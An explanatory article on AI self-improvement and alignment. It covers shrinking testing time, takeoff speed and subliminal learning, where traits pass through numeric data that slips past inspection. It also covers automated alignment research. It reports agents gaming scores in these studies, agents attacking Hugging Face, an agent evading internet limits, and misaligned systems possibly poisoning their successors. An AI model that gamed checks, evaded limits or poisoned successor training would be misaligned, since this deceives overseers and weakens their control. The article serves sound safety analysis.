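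In the discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik said that current language models do care about people's preferences, which is further than Yudkowsky would go. He thought the open question was whether much more powerful systems would keep caring when they worked for long periods or in unfamiliar situations. Leike is optimistic, but he told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman. People can still check much of what these models do and use training to correct many of the mistakes they find.

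The success of language models is strong evidence that developers can specify values well enough for ordinary requests, but weak evidence about whether a more powerful system would act on the values it can describe. Better evidence would come from situations where a model could gain by acting against its users' wishes and had no sign that anyone was checking. Such situations become harder to create as models get better at recognising tests.

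## What would self-improvement do to alignment?

Researchers can find and correct many faults in today's models, partly because they have months to study each model before the next arrives. Full automation of AI R&D would shorten that time. It would also let flawed systems help build their successors, which might inherit the flaws. But it would also give laboratories a huge supply of AI labour, and they could use some of it for alignment research.

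### Less time to test

In Chan and colleagues' example of an intelligence explosion, a year of progress at today's pace eventually takes five weeks. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and takes three months to test each one for dangerous behaviour. At the faster pace, it would release a model about every 12 days. If testing still took three months, each model would be seven or eight versions old by the time the testers finished. To keep up as well as before, they would have to finish in nine days.

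Three months is a realistic length for serious outside scrutiny. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and the company was cooperating.

AI can speed up some of this work by inventing test scenarios, running them and reading the transcripts. But other parts take a minimum amount of time. A fault that appears only after an agent has spent two weeks on a project can't be observed in nine days. Long training runs would give testers some extra time, but a company could keep changing an existing model in the meantime, and each change might make earlier test results less reliable.

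Tom Davidson told Transformer in 2025 that it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously" when the most extreme risks emerge. In an intelligence explosion, AI would advance fastest during that same period.

### A sudden jump or a steep climb

How much people can learn from their mistakes also depends on how suddenly AI reaches that speed. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump, as he had told Hanson in 2008. In 2022 he argued that people will have to align the first really dangerous system on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody able to try again.

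Christiano expected AI capabilities to rise fast but continuously. In a 2018 essay on the speed of AI takeoff, he predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At about 3% growth a year, doubling takes more than 20 years, so AI would already have transformed an economy that doubled in four years. Weaker systems would be in use everywhere, and people could study their failures before any system was able to take control. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could recover from the final failure, but he thought earlier failures would teach researchers a lot about preventing it.

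The evidence so far fits Christiano's picture better. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, a large change but not a leap. Researchers also got to study a serious failure, the attack on Hugging Face, while people could still contain it. But none of this evidence comes from a fully automated laboratory, so it can't rule out a jump later.

Even if AI progress speeds up continuously, it can become too fast for researchers to learn from early failures. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months. Measured at today's pace, AI advances by a little over three months during a three-month test at the start of this period, and by about a year and a half during one that ends when the pace has increased tenfold. Early failures would still be useful, but researchers would have less and less time to act on them. Christiano now thinks superintelligence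 could arrive within a year, which leaves much less time for learning than his 2018 essay suggested.

### How flaws could spread

AI systems already help write training data, build practice environments and grade other models' answers. A flaw in one of these systems could reach the next model through any of this work. For example, a grader that overlooks missing information will give high marks to a report that leaves out two failed runs, and so teach the next model to leave out failed runs.

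Chan and colleagues also warn that misaligned systems could deliberately "poison" the development of their successors. This could happen even if the system has no bad goals of its own. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so an outsider who took over an agent could subtly influence future systems.

An obvious precaution is to inspect everything an AI system writes before training another model on it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues published experiments on "subliminal learning", which suggest that inspection may not be enough. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiments, which work as follows:

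1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They throw away any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train another copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

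The student sometimes names cats far more often than before, although its training data contained only numbers. One likely explanation is that the teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it produces. Training the student to imitate those numbers then also shifts its preferences towards the teacher's.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In one set-up with wolves as the favourite animal, training and testing used the same opening instructions ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"), and the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When the researchers removed those instructions from the test, the share was only 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

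This is reassuring, because a laboratory can train all the weights of its most important models. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI models they trained through the company's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. Nief and colleagues therefore concentrated on open models, whose training they could control.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) later looked for the hidden signal in data from teacher models that tend to give malicious answers and from others that love owls. In each sequence, five tokens accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between a biased teacher and a neutral one. Finding those tokens and leaving them out of training might therefore be a defence.

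*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) tests a similar defence. In each example, the researchers excluded the first token where the teacher departed from what the untrained student would have written. This cut a measure of the teacher's influence from 2.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 examples, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000. The teacher's influence was therefore still greater with the larger dataset and the defence than with the smaller dataset and no defence, and laboratories often train on much more data than this.

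Subliminal learning is probably a smaller danger than a careless grader, which can pass on a flaw under any training method. But subliminal learning shows that a dataset can look harmless to a careful reader and still change a model's behaviour.

### Ten generations

Suppose each generation of AI has a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals to the next. The chance that the goals survive ten generations is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per generation, it is about 90%. In an intelligence explosion, ten generations might take a few months.

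This calculation assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the others, which may be wrong. Suppose a company uses the same alignment method throughout, and there is a 95% chance that the method always works and a 5% chance that it fails the first time. The chance that the goals survive ten generations is then 95%, the same as for one. The risk could also grow over time if a method that works on a slightly smarter model stops working on a much smarter one.

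The calculation also assumes that nobody can repair a mistake. The possibility of repair is the best reason to doubt that small errors must add up to disaster. If people or other AI systems had a 50% chance of noticing one generation's wrong goals and correcting them in the next, the chance of having the right goals would level off at about 91%, however many generations followed.

Repair works only if the checkers can detect the flaw. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that AI systems may make similar errors because they share weights, data and training methods. Suppose a checker catches 80% of failures before the flawed model can build a successor. The risk per generation falls from 5% to 1%, and the goals have a 90% chance of surviving ten generations. But if the checker shares half of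 the flaws and can't detect those, it catches only 40% of failures, and the chance drops to about 74%.

A company could reduce this risk by using checkers with a different origin, such as another company's models or an older model that people have studied for longer. It could also keep copies of earlier generations and go back to one if it discovers a problem. Going back would be much harder if the flawed model had learned to hide the problem, or if competitors were only a few weeks behind.

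### Putting AI to work on alignment

Much alignment research, like other AI research, consists of text and code, so the skills that speed up AI development should help with alignment too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of people limits progress, since the field has far more promising ideas than researchers to test them.

Researchers gave AI agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise machines smarter than themselves. The measure of success is how far training moves the strong model from the weak teacher's score toward the strong model's best possible score. If the teacher scores 60 and the strong model could score at most 80, a score of 70 after training means the method has closed half the gap.

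In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. In the example above, the scores would be 64.6 for the humans and 79.4 for the agents. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

The agents did 800 hours of research between them, which is more than those dates suggest. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would have done about 112. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, but their second-best made coding worse. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, though it cautions that this was an early trial of a single idea. Still, the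 method apparently suited the small models the agents were given better than it suited Claude Sonnet 4.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on several public tests, but another test was hidden from them.

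For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the score on the hidden test. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is better evidence of general progress than the April study provided. But even these larger models were far smaller than the leading systems.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

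The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test and improve it, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault. Picking the best of so many methods also exaggerates how good it is. If chance typically moves a score by three points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about eight points better than it really is. That can't explain a gap of 65 points, but the agents' freedom to learn from failed attempts might explain much of it.

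Another experiment comes closer to what self-improvement would require. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a set of simulated conversations and tasks to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. So a weaker model did a good part of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least by this measure. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of test that produced the final score, and the test covers only the ten faults.

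Agents cheated in both studies. In the April study, one agent was supposed to have the weak model teach the strong one mathematics. It noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In August, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

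### Can anyone check the results?

Both studies used problems with a clear score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important questions in alignment have no such score. Researchers training a model to code better can count how many of its programs work, but they can't safely give a very powerful model the opportunity to seize control to find out whether it would. They have to study weaker models or artificial situations, and then judge how well the results apply to the real case.

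People often make such judgements badly, and training can make the errors harder to find. If agents earn rewards for research that human reviewers approve of, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. This could happen even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

Combining many results is also a problem because they may share assumptions. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is 20%. AI could produce hundreds of papers in a week, and someone would still have to work out which assumptions they share.

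In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes the mistake might be the release of a dangerous system.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, reasonably replies that some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest because experiments or formal proofs can test it. He proposes automating that part first, doing a huge amount of it, and using the results to help automate the harder, more conceptual part safely. The August study is good evidence that his plan can at least begin. Anthropic similarly hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge questions with no clear score.

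It's less clear that the plan can be finished. Bowkis and colleagues object that an agent's success on checkable problems may not carry over to uncheckable ones, and that nobody can directly measure whether it has. They suggest practising on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. If non-experts can use AI to reach the experts' answers reliably, the same methods might help experts with questions they can't answer themselves. This would be a useful test, but methods that work on problems some people can solve might still not work on problems nobody can.

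Even successfully automating alignment research might not help enough if AI development speeds up more. Suppose AI makes development ten times as fast, but half the time in an alignment project goes to human judgement that can't be sped up. Alignment research then becomes at most twice as fast, so researchers complete at most a fifth as much for each step in capability. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agreed that AI development may well be easier to automate than alignment research. He also called restraint in building more capable systems "extremely important", even if alignment research is successfully automated.

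### Slowing down on purpose

Companies have already slowed down, though only briefly. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported in August 2026. Anthropic announced that month that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then promised a much broader pause affecting its most capable models. OpenAI was introducing GPT-6.2 by 17 November.

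Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a more lasting approach in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can reveal how fast a company is moving, but they don't slow it down unless someone acts on what they find.

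A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to get ahead, and the faster progress is, the further ahead they get. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, a company that paused for two weeks would miss as much progress as is now made in 20 weeks. Companies would therefore find it hardest to pause when pausing would do the most good, which is a strong argument for agreeing on rules beforehand.

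Chan and colleagues suggest several such rules. Governments could require adequate safety measures before a company continues developing or using automated researchers, or limit how much a system's capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres and to check that companies and other countries keep to an agreement.

Checking would be difficult because much of this research happens out of sight. Field and colleagues found that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI systems capable of AI research for internal use. Almost all the researchers they interviewed favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines", meaning limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI system crossed them. Scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 proposed one such line, that no AI system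 should improve itself "without explicit human approval". This would rule out a laboratory that runs without people, but it would still allow a manager to approve every suggestion without careful review.

There are serious arguments against slowing down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that delay would postpone medical cures and other benefits, and that a government could abuse its powers by holding back every company except a favoured one. In September, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Donald Trump promised that month never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His opposition matters a great deal for any forecast because binding limits on the leading American companies would probably need US government support.

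Any forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project's for 2027, could therefore be much too early. A delay would be most useful for alignment if it came after AI became good at safety research but before AI took over its own development. In Chan and colleagues' example, a three-month pause at the peak would let testers finish one evaluation before the model became obsolete.
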